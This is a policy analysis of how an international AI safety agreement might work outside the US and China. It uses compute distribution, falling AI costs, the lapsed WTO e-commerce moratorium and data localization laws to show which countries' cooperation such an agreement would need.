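Countries other than the United States and China have a small share of the world's AI computing power, but it is still a large amount. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 giant AI data centres were running or under construction in July 2026. Together they represent about 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of the world's AI computing, which implies a total of about 44 million. If 18 percent of this total is outside the United States and China, the other countries have the equivalent of about 8 million H100s. This figure is rough because it combines two sets of estimates. A month-long training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about ten thousand H100s, so these countries could in principle host hundreds of such runs at once. A limit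 set far above today's largest models would involve only a handful of these countries.

Few of the host countries are poor. In June 2025, according to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77 percent of the capacity in data centres that rent out space. Upper-middle-income countries, including China and Malaysia, had 18 percent, lower-middle-income countries 5 percent, and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent. But some developing countries are adding capacity quickly. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and Google promised about $15 billion for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. An agreement that needed the main host countries would need perhaps a dozen governments from the Global South, including some of its richest.

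American companies own or operate much of this foreign capacity, which gives Washington another way to reach it. The World Bank reports that the United States accounts for an estimated 87 percent of the world's cloud computing exports. According to Epoch AI, even the "sovereign AI" projects that other governments support, which made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, seem to belong mostly to companies. But a foreign owner can't admit inspectors if the host government won't let them into the country.

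### Falling costs and open-weight models

The small group's advantage depends on dangerous AI remaining expensive. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the price of answering 75 percent correctly fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

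The rate varies widely around this average. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, and about two years later the decline has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. At the slowest of these rates, the $1,000 task would still cost about $96 after two years. Test scores also don't fully reflect the cost of real work, which includes checking the results.

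These figures measure the cost of using an existing model, so they don't imply that anyone in a poorer country could train a frontier model. They do imply that poorer countries and criminals will soon be able to afford today's best capabilities. That weakens the threat to withhold chips, because a country content with last year's capabilities needs far fewer chips.

Training costs fall more slowly. The efficiency of training algorithms has doubled about every eight months, according to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, which draws on research by Epoch AI and gives a range of 5 to 14 months. Developers therefore need half as much computation to reach the same performance after each doubling. A dollar also buys twice as much computation about every two and a half years. Together these trends cut the cost of training a model of fixed ability by a factor of

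2^(12/8) × 2^(12/30) ≈ 2.8 × 1.3 ≈ 3.7 per year

A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $270 million next year, $72 million the year after and $1.4 million after five years. These figures are very uncertain, and the five-year cost could range from $60,000 to $13 million depending on how fast algorithms improve. The calculation also assumes that the best methods spread, although leading companies keep many of theirs secret.

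Limits on training computation would have to fall as training became more efficient. If efficiency doubled three times in two years, reaching a given ability would take an eighth of the computation. A model that now needs 10,000 H100s for a month of training would need 1,250. Each time the parties lowered the limit to match, it would apply to many more data centres in many more countries.

Open-weight models make AI capabilities available even in countries that train no models. The best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less on several tests, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The gap may be wider on long, complicated tasks. But if the pattern holds, someone with a gaming computer can run a model close to last year's frontier, and export controls on data-centre chips won't prevent that.

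Supporters of a small group can answer that only a few companies can make such models. If their governments stopped them from publishing dangerous weights, no one else could download them. This is a good answer for now, but it requires China's cooperation, because many leading Chinese developers publish their weights. The United States, meanwhile, is loosening its controls on weights. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule formally removed a control on exporting certain model weights, which the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025. A rule against publication also works only while every capable developer obeys it. The United Arab Emirates has released open-weight models since 2023, and falling training costs will let more countries do so.

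### What minerals are worth in a negotiation

The Democratic Republic of Congo mines roughly three quarters of the world's cobalt, and its export suspension in 2025 about doubled the price within months. But a chip contains only a tiny amount of cobalt, in some of its wiring, so even a price many times higher would barely raise the cost of making one. Most Congolese cobalt is also refined in China, so an embargo would hurt Chinese refiners long before it affected American AI companies.

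Tantalum is more important to electronics. Chips and the capacitors on server boards contain it, and Congo and Rwanda mine more than half of the world's supply. But the two countries are adversaries, and in 2024 M23 rebels seized the area around Rubaya, which has Congo's most important tantalum mines. The Congolese government does not control those mines, so it could hardly threaten to withhold their output.

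China's experience suggests that refining gives more leverage than mining. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and its export restrictions in 2025 helped persuade the United States to suspend a major expansion of its own export controls. But China is an AI power, and no other developing country has comparable control over a material that chipmakers need.

Minerals may still help a country obtain investment. Indonesia, the largest nickel producer, banned exports of unprocessed ore in 2020, and foreign companies built smelters there. The European Union won a WTO case against the ban in 2022, but Indonesia appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which has too few members to hear cases, and kept the ban. Congo might similarly ask for processing plants or a data centre in return for reliable supplies, and it could do so without any AI safety agreement.

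### Which functions need which countries

An agreement limited to the AI powers could do some useful things now, but it would gradually lose control as training costs fell. The table lists the countries whose cooperation each function of the agreement would need now and after costs fall.

| Function | While dangerous models are expensive to train | Once they are cheap to train |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | AI powers and hosts of very large data centres | Most states with data centres |
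| Testing before release | States with frontier developers | Every state with a capable developer |
| Inspections | Hosts of large data centres | Most states, with far more sites |
| Incident reporting | AI powers for urgent alerts, nearly everyone for full coverage | Nearly everyone |
| Chip controls | Chip-making, transit and host states | The same states, with less effect |
| Limits on publishing weights | States with developers near the frontier | Nearly everyone |
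| Action against misuse | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone |

The case for an agreement among a small group of countries is strongest for limits on training. The United States could forbid its companies to exceed a limit anywhere in the world, and China could do the same. A company that moved its headquarters abroad to avoid the limit would still need chips. The two governments would need help only from the few countries where someone could assemble enough chips, and the United States could refuse to license chips for a host country that did not cooperate. Testing before release also requires few countries, because the developer's home government can require it and a test in California would be just as informative if Ghana had not joined the agreement.

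Inspectors, however, have to enter the country where the machines are. If a Chinese company rented a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor, neither China nor the United States could send inspectors there without Malaysia's permission. Remote checks might reduce the need for visits. Belfield describes one proposal in which an auditor sends mathematical problems to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be in use for an unreported training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. But someone still has to confirm on site that the operator has listed all its chips.

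Incident reporting needs the widest membership. The United States and China can warn each other about an emergency in one of their own companies, but they may not hear about an AI failure in a Brazilian bank or a Kenyan hospital unless someone there reports it. Each additional country makes the reporting more complete, but the system still works if one refuses to join, so each country has little bargaining power.

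A ban on publishing dangerous weights has the opposite problem, because one country with a capable developer could undo it even if all the others complied. Such a country could ask for a lot in return for agreeing. While training remains expensive, there are few such countries, and the poorest are not among them. Chip controls fall in between. Malaysia could do considerable damage by ignoring smuggling, while a country with little trade in electronics could do almost none.

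The choice of forum can increase the number of countries that must consent to an agreement. If the AI powers negotiated under a consensus rule, Bolivia could block a limit on models that nobody there could train. The AI powers could avoid this by signing a separate treaty, but they might then find it harder to ask Malaysia to allow inspections.

### When dangerous models become cheap

Frontier models could remain expensive even as older capabilities become cheap. If the main danger is losing control of a system more capable than any before it, the companies that build the largest models will face it first, and an agreement among their governments would cover most of the risk. If the danger is that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon, the cost of reaching that ability matters more. That cost could fall from a billion dollars to a few million within about five years, on the central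 estimate above. Belfield accepts that the case for governing AI through chips would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites.

After that, an agreement could no longer rely on monitoring a few companies. Police in each country would have to catch people who misuse models, laboratories that make DNA to order would have to check their customers, and hospitals and banks would need defences against AI-assisted attacks. A country that did none of this might become a base for attackers, even if it had no data centre. Poorer countries' cooperation would therefore become more valuable, but they would also need more outside help to provide it.

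This gives the AI powers a reason to negotiate now and developing countries a reason to wait. The AI powers can offer less for cooperation now, while they can do without most of the Global South, and training regulators and setting up reporting offices takes years. A developing country might get more for its help later. But it would run the same risks in the meantime, and if frontier AI gave the United States or China an overwhelming economic or military lead, the developing country might lose bargaining power before it could use it.

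## What the WTO's digital trade disputes show about agreement by consensus

Developing countries have already made a promise at the WTO about a technology that others own. In 1998, WTO members pledged not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. This e-commerce moratorium cost them little at first, because most films, books and programs still crossed borders on discs or paper. As downloads replaced these physical goods, the pledge covered more trade, and some governments concluded that they had given up more than they intended. The moratorium lapsed in March 2026.

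### Twenty-eight years of renewals

Ministers adopted the moratorium only until their next conference. It lapsed when the 1999 Seattle conference failed, and ministers restored it at Doha two years later, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. They then renewed it at every conference, usually for about two years. Each renewal needed consensus, so every member could ask for something in return.

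WTO members never agreed on what an electronic transmission is. *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization* (Jose and Kaukab, 2025) explains why this worries the moratorium's opponents. A company that once shipped a spare part can now send a design file for a 3D printer, and the importing country can no longer collect the duty on the part. Opponents also want to be able to protect their young digital industries. Supporters reply that duties on downloads would raise costs for small businesses in poorer countries and be hard to collect, since customs officers can't easily value or track a file.

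By late 2025, India, South Africa and Bangladesh wanted the moratorium to end. The African, Caribbean and Pacific group, which consists almost entirely of developing countries, proposed keeping it until the next conference while members gathered more evidence about its effects. So poorer countries were divided well before ministers met.

### The quarrel over lost revenue

The revenue from a duty is the value of the imports times the tariff rate, and economists disagree about both numbers. The best-known high estimate comes from *Growing Trade in Electronic Transmissions* (2019), by Rashmi Banga, an economist at UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Banga took 49 kinds of goods that companies can sell as files, including films, books, music, software and video games, and projected how physical imports would have grown if earlier trends had continued. Banga counted the gap between projected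 and recorded imports as trade that had moved online, then applied the highest duties that WTO rules allow each country to charge. On these assumptions, developing countries lost about $10 billion a year in revenue, and rich countries less than $300 million.

Economists at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, found much smaller effects. Andrea Andrenelli and Javier López González estimated in 2023 that the average loss was about 0.1 percent of government revenue. They used the duties countries actually charge, which are often far below the legal maximum. They also argued that most developing countries could replace the money with value-added tax on digital imports.

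Suppose a country would have imported $100 million of films and software on discs, and it may charge a duty of up to 30 percent but actually charges 8 percent. The estimated revenue loss is $30 million at the legal maximum and $8 million at the actual rate. Both figures could be too high, since a streaming subscription costs less than the discs it replaces and a duty would lead some people to buy less. A value-added tax of 15 percent would raise $15 million from the same imports, but Jose and Kaukab report that opponents reply that many developing countries lack the administrative systems to collect it effectively.

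The estimates disagree partly because they use different units. Developing countries' governments together collect several trillion dollars a year, so $10 billion is also only about 0.1 or 0.2 percent of their revenue. The share lost would be larger in countries that rely heavily on customs duties.

Such sums hardly explain why a dispute over the moratorium could bring down a conference. The moratorium's opponents also wanted to be able to impose duties later, when they might have digital industries to protect. Indonesia prepared for this in 2018 by adding software and other digital goods to its tariff schedule at a rate of zero. A limit on AI training would similarly take away an option that few developing countries could use now.

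### Yaoundé, March 2026

In November 2025 the United States proposed making the moratorium permanent. It was already writing the same promise into trade deals with partners such as the European Union, Japan, Malaysia and Cambodia. In *WTO General Council Meeting*, the US ambassador to the WTO, Joseph Barloon (2026), later called the issue a "litmus test" of whether the WTO could still be relevant. That made it politically harder to settle for another short renewal.

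Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 March until the early hours of 30 March. According to Kanth's *MC14* (2026), the United States reduced its demand from a permanent moratorium to at least ten years, and then to four. According to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*, Jamaica's minister, who led the talks on the subject, circulated a draft with options between four and six years. The last version would have kept the moratorium until 31 December 2030, which is why some accounts call it a four-year extension and others a five-year one.

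Brazil refused a renewal longer than two years. *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations* (Goh, 2026) lists the three objections Brazil made at the closing session: a longer term would break with the practice of two-year renewals, nobody had defined electronic transmissions, and developing countries would lose control over their digital policies. Digital Watch adds that Brazil wanted time to reassess because of developments such as AI and 3D printing.

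Türkiye also would not go beyond two years. Participants told Kanth it wanted anything longer balanced by results on agriculture and other subjects. Brazil argued over the agriculture text at the same closing session, but did not mention farming in its three objections to the moratorium.

India had wanted the moratorium to end, but Kanth's sources say that during the conference it accepted a four-year extension under pressure from Washington. It did so without getting the permanent right it had long sought to buy food for public stocks at official prices. India still blocked the investment agreement, and was the only member doing so after South Africa and Türkiye dropped their objections.

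Other disputes became tied to the moratorium. Colombia, Bangladesh and India linked it to a second expiring moratorium, which prevented certain complaints under TRIPS against countries that had broken no rule. IISD reports that ministers agreed on the direction of a plan for WTO reform, but that its formal adoption depended on a deal about digital duties. Goh reports that the United States apparently told African governments it would extend their trade preferences only if they accepted a permanent moratorium. If so, a rich country was using an unrelated issue as leverage, as the developing countries were.

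The talks also ran out of time. A session due to end at one in the afternoon was still going near midnight, and some ministers had already left for the airport, according to the Director-General's statement in *MC14 Reactions* (2026). Cameroon later complained that most ministers leave such conferences after about two days, before the real decisions begin, according to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026).

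### Two accounts of the failure

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) blamed Brazil and Türkiye. Its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says that the two countries blocked the extension, which the other 164 members had agreed to. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, stressed that the United States had repeatedly revised its offers.

Kanth and Goh wrote for the Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia that usually supports developing countries in trade disputes. Their sources blamed the United States for overreaching. They said it insisted first on a permanent moratorium and then on a long one, while obstructing what other members wanted on agriculture, reform and TRIPS. Officials from several small countries thought members could have renewed the moratorium for two years without much argument.

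USTR was defending its own negotiators, and the Third World Network relied mostly on anonymous sources, but their accounts are compatible on the main point. Greer complained that the WTO could not extend the moratorium "for longer than two years", which suggests that a two-year extension was available. Brazil refused the longer extension that the United States wanted, and the United States refused the shorter one. USTR's figure of 164 overstates the enthusiasm for its proposal, because the consensus rule counts silent members as accepting.

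Neither country had much to lose if the moratorium lapsed. The United States already had promises from nearly all its major trading partners, and Brazil regained the freedom to charge duties. IDOS's *After Yaoundé* (2026) argues that the moratorium was a proxy for a deeper unwillingness to compromise. That may be right, but the talks could have failed without any deeper hostility, because both governments could accept having no agreement.

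The WTO's General Council took up the issue next, at its meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 May. Türkiye said it would no longer block a temporary extension, according to the WTO's *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum* (2026). Brazil still opposed a four-year renewal, and the United States withdrew its compromise when the meeting ended. That compromise had included language on the digital divide and technical help for poorer countries, so they lost those too. An article based on a Reuters report, *US Seeks Moratorium on E-Commerce Duties Amid WTO Deadline* (2026), describes the deadlock as part of a broader dispute between the United States and Brazil. Brazil's opposition may therefore have had as much to do with that dispute as with digital trade.

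The United States and 18 other members then promised not to charge such duties on one another from 8 May. Digital Policy Alert's *Argentina* lists eight Latin American countries among them, including Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay.

### An agreement without the hardest issues

A larger group of 71 members began exploratory talks on broader digital trade rules in 2017. Formal negotiations started in 2019, led by Australia, Japan and Singapore. China joined that year, and participation eventually reached 91 members. Because the result would be a plurilateral agreement, the participants didn't need to satisfy India, which stayed out.

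They still lost the most ambitious part of the text because the United States withdrew its support in October 2023 for proposals on the free flow of data, data localization and source code. The Biden administration said that Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies. Negotiators then dropped the data provisions. Brazil later made much the same argument about the moratorium, saying that a government should not give up powers it may need over a technology that is still changing.

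The participants finished their Agreement on Electronic Commerce in July 2024. It covers electronic signatures and invoices, paperless customs forms and digital payments, and permanently bans customs duties on electronic transmissions. Many of its other provisions require governments only to "endeavour" to do something. Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, welcomed the result in *Important but modest success as WTO e-commerce negotiations are finalised*. Nine of the 91 participants did not endorse the text, including Brazil, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United States. The United States wanted a broader exception for national security.

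The supporters asked in February 2025 to add the agreement to the WTO's rulebook. Seven members objected, and Jose and Kaukab show that their reasons differed. Brazil thought the promises of technical help were weak. Indonesia and Türkiye disliked the permanent ban on duties. India wanted to protect the WTO's existing work programme on e-commerce, which included all members, and Bangladesh feared that such agreements would push agriculture and development down the agenda. Better development terms might have won over Brazil but would not have resolved India's objection. A second request in December 2025 also failed.

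On 28 March 2026, during the Yaoundé conference, the supporters announced that they would apply the agreement among themselves while still seeking to add it to the WTO's rulebook. Under the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), the agreement takes effect once 45 of them have formally accepted it. Early reports counted 66 signatories, and later ones counted 67 because they included the European Union as well as its 27 member states. The 39 signatories from outside the EU include China and 19 members of the G77. Benin, Burkina Faso, The Gambia and Laos, all least developed countries at the time, also signed. The United States, India and Brazil did not sign.

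### The dispute over WTO status

The group planned to use the WTO's staff and facilities. The Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, agreed to receive the members' formal acceptances, and the WTO Secretariat was to service the agreement, including its system for settling disputes. Before the July 2026 General Council meeting, India circulated a list of legal questions, detailed in Kanth (2026), *WTO*. India asked what authority the Director-General had to act for an agreement that members had twice failed to adopt by consensus. It also asked whether the planned committee, which would report to the General Council every year, was a WTO body.

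Pakistan joined India in questioning the WTO status of the e-commerce agreement but said it had no problem with the content, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The United States and Brazil, which had been on opposite sides of the moratorium dispute two months earlier, also questioned the agreement's status. Although the United States had just set up a plurilateral pledge of its own, it insisted that the e-commerce deal was not a WTO agreement.

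China, Singapore and the EU defended the arrangement. The EU argued in EEAS's *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026) that no WTO rule stops members from applying an agreement before it enters the rulebook, and that countries outside it take on no obligations. The Director-General added that international law allowed her to receive the acceptances. These answers deal with the legal duties of countries that stayed out, but don't fully address Pakistan's complaint that some members had used a shared institution without consulting the rest.

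At the General Council meeting of 5 and 6 October, the United States again said that the Director-General had exceeded her authority and the EU again disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the meeting produced no decision on the lapsed moratorium.

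The E-Commerce Agreement is moving ahead slowly. Its supporters hope to bring it into force by mid-2027 (Omnitrans, *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force*, 2026). Switzerland opened a public consultation on 14 October that runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026). On 30 November the Director-General told members that no negotiating area had yet returned to substantive talks (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026). Ministers will not meet again until 2028.

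### What one objector could do to an AI agreement

All WTO members have the same formal right to object, but some are better able to use it than others. India gave way on the moratorium and Türkiye followed in May, while Brazil held out. An African participant told Kanth that several small countries in Africa and South America knew they lacked the weight to block the moratorium at the end, but "played hard to extract something of value". In an AI negotiation by consensus, large developing countries could probably sustain a veto, while most of the others would threaten one to get more in return for their consent. Even if concessions satisfied the smaller countries, negotiators would still have to win over the larger ones.

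The moratorium also shows why the default outcome matters when decisions require consensus. It expired unless every member agreed to renew it, so one objector could end it. If members had made it permanent in 1998, one objector could have blocked its repeal. An AI safety agreement under the consensus rule would be vulnerable either way. If a training limit expired every two years, any party could end it by refusing to renew it. If the limit lasted until all parties agreed to change it, one party could block an update even as better algorithms made the limit obsolete.

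Brazil reasonably wanted to review a promise about a changing technology, and governments will want the same for AI. Parties to an AI agreement could provide for this by letting a majority, or a technical body with members from several regions, revise the limit on a fixed schedule. A country that lost such a vote could leave the agreement, but it couldn't stop the others from continuing.

### Grievances from other negotiations

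Linking issues did a lot of damage at Yaoundé, but it has also produced agreements. At the WTO's Bali conference in 2013, the United States accepted temporary protection for public food stocks, mainly to secure the Trade Facilitation Agreement, as Kanth recalls. The protection was valuable to India and other countries with food-stock programmes, and the agreement gave the United States customs reforms. At Yaoundé, the United States wanted a longer moratorium than before but, according to the Third World Network, offered nothing on agriculture. This comparison supports the case for a bargain, but only if the AI powers are willing to offer what other countries ask for.

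In an AI negotiation, governments might attach demands about tariffs or licences for importing chips. A Brazilian government angry about American chip rules could withhold consent to inspections until Washington changed them. Linking an agreement to chip access would help, since the AI powers can provide that benefit. Linking it to disputes such as farm subsidies would make safety depend on issues that AI negotiators have no power to settle. Keeping the talks separate from trade would reduce this risk, but a government under pressure over trade can still raise the subject in any forum.

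### Smaller groups and mixed coalitions

The e-commerce group has shown that willing countries can go ahead over others' objections. But almost ten years will have passed between the first talks and the earliest date the agreement is likely to take effect, and its text leaves out the most contentious subjects. If governments took that long to agree on rules for frontier AI, they would be regulating models that had already been superseded.

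The absence of the United States would also matter much more for a limit on frontier AI training than for the digital trade agreement, because the limit would exempt most of the computing power it was meant to control. Companies in the 67 WTO members that signed the trade agreement can benefit from common rules on electronic signatures even if American companies don't follow them.

The objections of July 2026 suggest that a small AI group should be careful about relying on a larger organization's authority. If the United States, China and a few others wrote a safety agreement and then asked a UN agency to inspect data centres under it, countries outside the group could challenge the agency's role even if they liked the rules. The group could pay for its own secretariat instead, but it would then look more like an exclusive club. It could also ask all UN members to approve using the agency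 before starting, but that would bring back some of the bargaining that a small group avoids.

None of these disputes simply divided richer countries from poorer ones. The Gambia and the EU are in the same digital trade group, and the United States eventually sided with India against the group's use of WTO institutions. Governments' general statements about plurilateral agreements are a poor guide to what they will sign. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group said nothing positive about such agreements in its paper on WTO reform, although two thirds of its members had joined the one on investment. Governments that warn of AI gatekeeping in a UN speech might likewise accept particular safety rules if these came with useful help.

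### Where the comparison fails

A safety agreement need not use the WTO or its consensus rule. Governments could adopt a treaty by majority vote or negotiate it in a small group, and in either case a country with no frontier AI developers, such as Brazil, could not stop the others from signing. But the United States and China could still refuse to join. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the nuclear-armed states joined.

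The consequences of failure also differ. When the moratorium lapsed, no duties took effect automatically, and members had already been through a similar gap after Seattle, so they could wait for better terms. If governments believed that a frontier model might soon escape human control, waiting would look much more dangerous, and Brazil and the United States might both settle for less than they wanted. Until then, an AI negotiation would be more like the one in Yaoundé, with each side thinking it could do without a deal.

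## Data localization and national control of computing

Data localization is a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country. Negotiators of the WTO's e-commerce agreement dropped proposed rules on where companies may keep data, so signatories can still require local storage. Data localization could hinder an AI safety agreement because inspectors may need records that cannot legally leave the country, and because local processing requires data centres inside the country. But it also gives the host government more power over those data centres.

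### What the laws require

The mildest data localization rules require a company to keep a copy of its data in the country but let it keep other copies abroad. Stricter rules forbid storage abroad but still allow brief processing there. The strictest also require processing to happen within the country, so a bank could not send customer records to an AI model running in another country.

India's rule on payments data restricts storage much more than processing. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, gave payment companies six months to start storing all their payment data only in India. According to The Week's *Data related to payments to be stored only in India* (2019), it later clarified that they could process payments abroad if they deleted the foreign copy and brought the data back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first. In 2021 the central bank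 enforced the rule by barring Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers for almost a year.

Indonesia applies its strictest data localization rules to government bodies and finance. Public bodies must generally store and process their electronic data in the country, and banks must keep their data centres there unless the financial regulator makes an exception. Most other private companies may use foreign servers if Indonesian authorities can still supervise them. A 2022 law allows companies to send personal data to countries that protect it adequately, or elsewhere under binding safeguards. But by December 2025 the government had not issued the detailed rules or set up the authority meant to oversee transfers, according to the OECD's *Digital Trade Review of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations*. The authority still did not exist in May 2026, according to *Menyoal Jelang Diberlakukannya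 ART Indonesia-AS dalam Waktu Dekat* (2026), an article from Indonesia's parliament, the DPR.

Vietnam replaced its cybersecurity law on 1 July 2026 but kept the localization rules. Foreign online services that process Vietnamese users' data must store it in Vietnam and open an office there, subject to detailed government rules, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners in *Vietnam's new Cybersecurity Law to come into effect 1 July 2026*. These requirements would probably cover chatbot providers. Companies must also give user information to the Ministry of Public Security on request, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes revised cybersecurity law, retains data localization rules* (2025). The storage requirement does not itself forbid keeping a second copy abroad. But a separate law, in force since July 2025, requires companies to get a ministry's approval before sending "core" data, which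 is broadly defined, out of the country.

### Reasons for localization and its costs

Governments want access to the data. India's central bank said it needed "unfettered access" to payments data for supervision, according to Scroll.in's *Payments can be processed abroad but data should be stored in India*. When records are on an American server, foreign police often have to request them through the US authorities, which can take months. A local copy avoids the delay, but in Vietnam it also helps the police identify the government's critics.

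Privacy is a weaker reason for localization, since hackers can break into a server in any country. In June 2024 an attack on a national data centre in Surabaya disrupted more than 200 Indonesian government agencies, and most of the data had no backup. Localization can also bring business to local data centre companies, though data centres employ few people once they are built.

Some governments also fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Storing Nayara's data in India would not have kept it usable if Microsoft still controlled the software needed to use it.

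Economists generally oppose strict localization because it forces companies to duplicate equipment or buy more expensive local services. The OECD cites an estimate that if every country let data cross borders freely with safeguards, exports would rise by 3.6 percent and world output by 1.8 percent, or about $2 trillion a year. But the estimate covers data-flow rules in general and assumes that every country makes the change, so it is weak evidence of what Indonesia would gain by repealing its own localization rules. The OECD also cites research linking restrictive data rules to lower productivity, but the evidence is stronger for limits on how companies use data at home than for limits on sending it abroad.

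Localization has spread anyway. The OECD counted two localization measures in Southeast Asia in 2012 and twelve in 2023, ten of them in its most restrictive class. A government may reasonably accept some economic cost to reduce the risk of losing access to its payment system.

### National computing projects

Several governments want national control of AI chips for similar reasons. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion, and by late 2025 the mission was offering researchers and start-ups subsidized access to around 38,000 chips. Also in 2024, Brazil announced a plan to spend 23 billion reais on AI over four years, with part of the money going to a powerful supercomputer. Such projects put into practice India's claim that every nation has a right to develop its own models.

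National computing programmes provide only partial independence. Private companies own most of the chips in India's programme, and American companies designed nearly all of them. The Indian government can decide who gets a subsidy, but it could not replace the chips if the United States stopped their sale.

These projects could also fall under a safety agreement. The Indian programme's chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP of training in about eight days if they were all Nvidia H100s in one place, but they are of various types and spread among many providers, so a run of that size would be much harder to organize. India might object more strongly to inspections of a national project than to inspections of a data centre that an American company runs for its own customers, particularly if the project also served the military.

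### What trade agreements allow

Newer trade agreements often ban localization. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids them from requiring companies to use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business. The CPTPP, whose members include Japan, Malaysia, Mexico and Vietnam, has similar rules but makes exceptions for legitimate public policies. A government that restricts data transfers must not discriminate arbitrarily or restrict them more than its policy requires, and other members can challenge the restriction.

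The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) gives each government more discretion over data transfers. Its 15 members, which signed it in 2020, include China, Japan, Australia and all ten countries then in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. A member may restrict data transfers if it itself considers the restriction necessary for a public policy goal. Other members may not dispute restrictions that it considers necessary for its essential security, and they cannot use RCEP's dispute system for any part of the e-commerce chapter, which contains the data-transfer rules.

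Vietnam belongs to both the CPTPP and RCEP. Under the CPTPP, Japan could argue before a panel that Vietnam could investigate crimes with a local copy of user data and did not also need to restrict transfers abroad. Under RCEP, Vietnam would decide for itself whether the restriction was necessary.

An exception worded like RCEP's would be dangerous in an AI safety agreement. A government could close a data centre to inspectors by declaring it essential to national security, and no other party could challenge the decision. The AI powers would probably want such an exception too, since their militaries use frontier models. A narrower version could let a state keep inspectors out of a military site but require it to declare the number of chips there, so other parties would at least know how much computing power they could not check.

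### The US agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia

The United States stopped promoting rules on data flows at the WTO in 2023, but two years later it began putting them into bilateral deals. It signed the *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* in October 2025 and the *Indonesia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* in February 2026. Malaysia and Indonesia both negotiated under the threat of high American tariffs.

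Each promised to ensure that companies can transfer data electronically "across trusted borders" with appropriate protection, but neither text defines a trusted border. In an annex, Indonesia also agreed to recognize the United States as a country with adequate data protection and not to require local processing, particularly of financial data. The commitment on processing applies only if Indonesian authorities have immediate, direct, complete and ongoing access to the information abroad. This arrangement could serve as a compromise for AI inspections, because it gives a regulator access without requiring the data to be in a particular country.

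Malaysia must consult Washington before making a new digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", while Indonesia must only "communicate with" Washington. The text does not require Indonesia to get American approval to cooperate with other countries, although a legislator, Chusnunia Chalim, complained that it would, according to the state news agency Antara News. But if either country makes a preferential economic agreement that endangers essential U.S. interests, and consultations fail, the United States may end its own agreement with that country and bring back the original tariff.

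An AI safety treaty would probably not count as a digital trade agreement. A Chinese offer that combined AI services with rules on data flows might count as one, and Malaysia would then have to discuss it with Washington before agreeing to it.

Both countries also promised to align with US export controls and to stop their companies from undermining them. Malaysia's promise covers "all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". If "in force" includes controls adopted after the signing, Malaysia would have to align with the November 2026 rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Indonesia's annex provides for sharing data on controlled exports and cooperating on end-use checks, which establish who is using exported goods and for what. Such checks could help enforce an AI safety agreement, but China would be unlikely to accept them as neutral inspections because their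 purpose is to enforce US law.

The deals also bar each government from demanding source code as a condition of doing business, with exceptions for specific investigations and inspections.

### Their legal status

On 20 February 2026, the day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorize them. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then declared his country's agreement "null and void", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified* (2026). The government backed away from this statement the next day but confirmed it the day after, CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia* reports. Neither side had issued a formal notice ending the agreement, according to RANE's *Malaysia, U.S.: Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026).

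The economist Tham Siew Yean writes in Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* that the clauses on digital trade and security arguably survived the ruling, because they did not depend on the emergency-powers law. Even so, Malaysia had not ratified the agreement, which was to take effect only after both governments completed their legal procedures.

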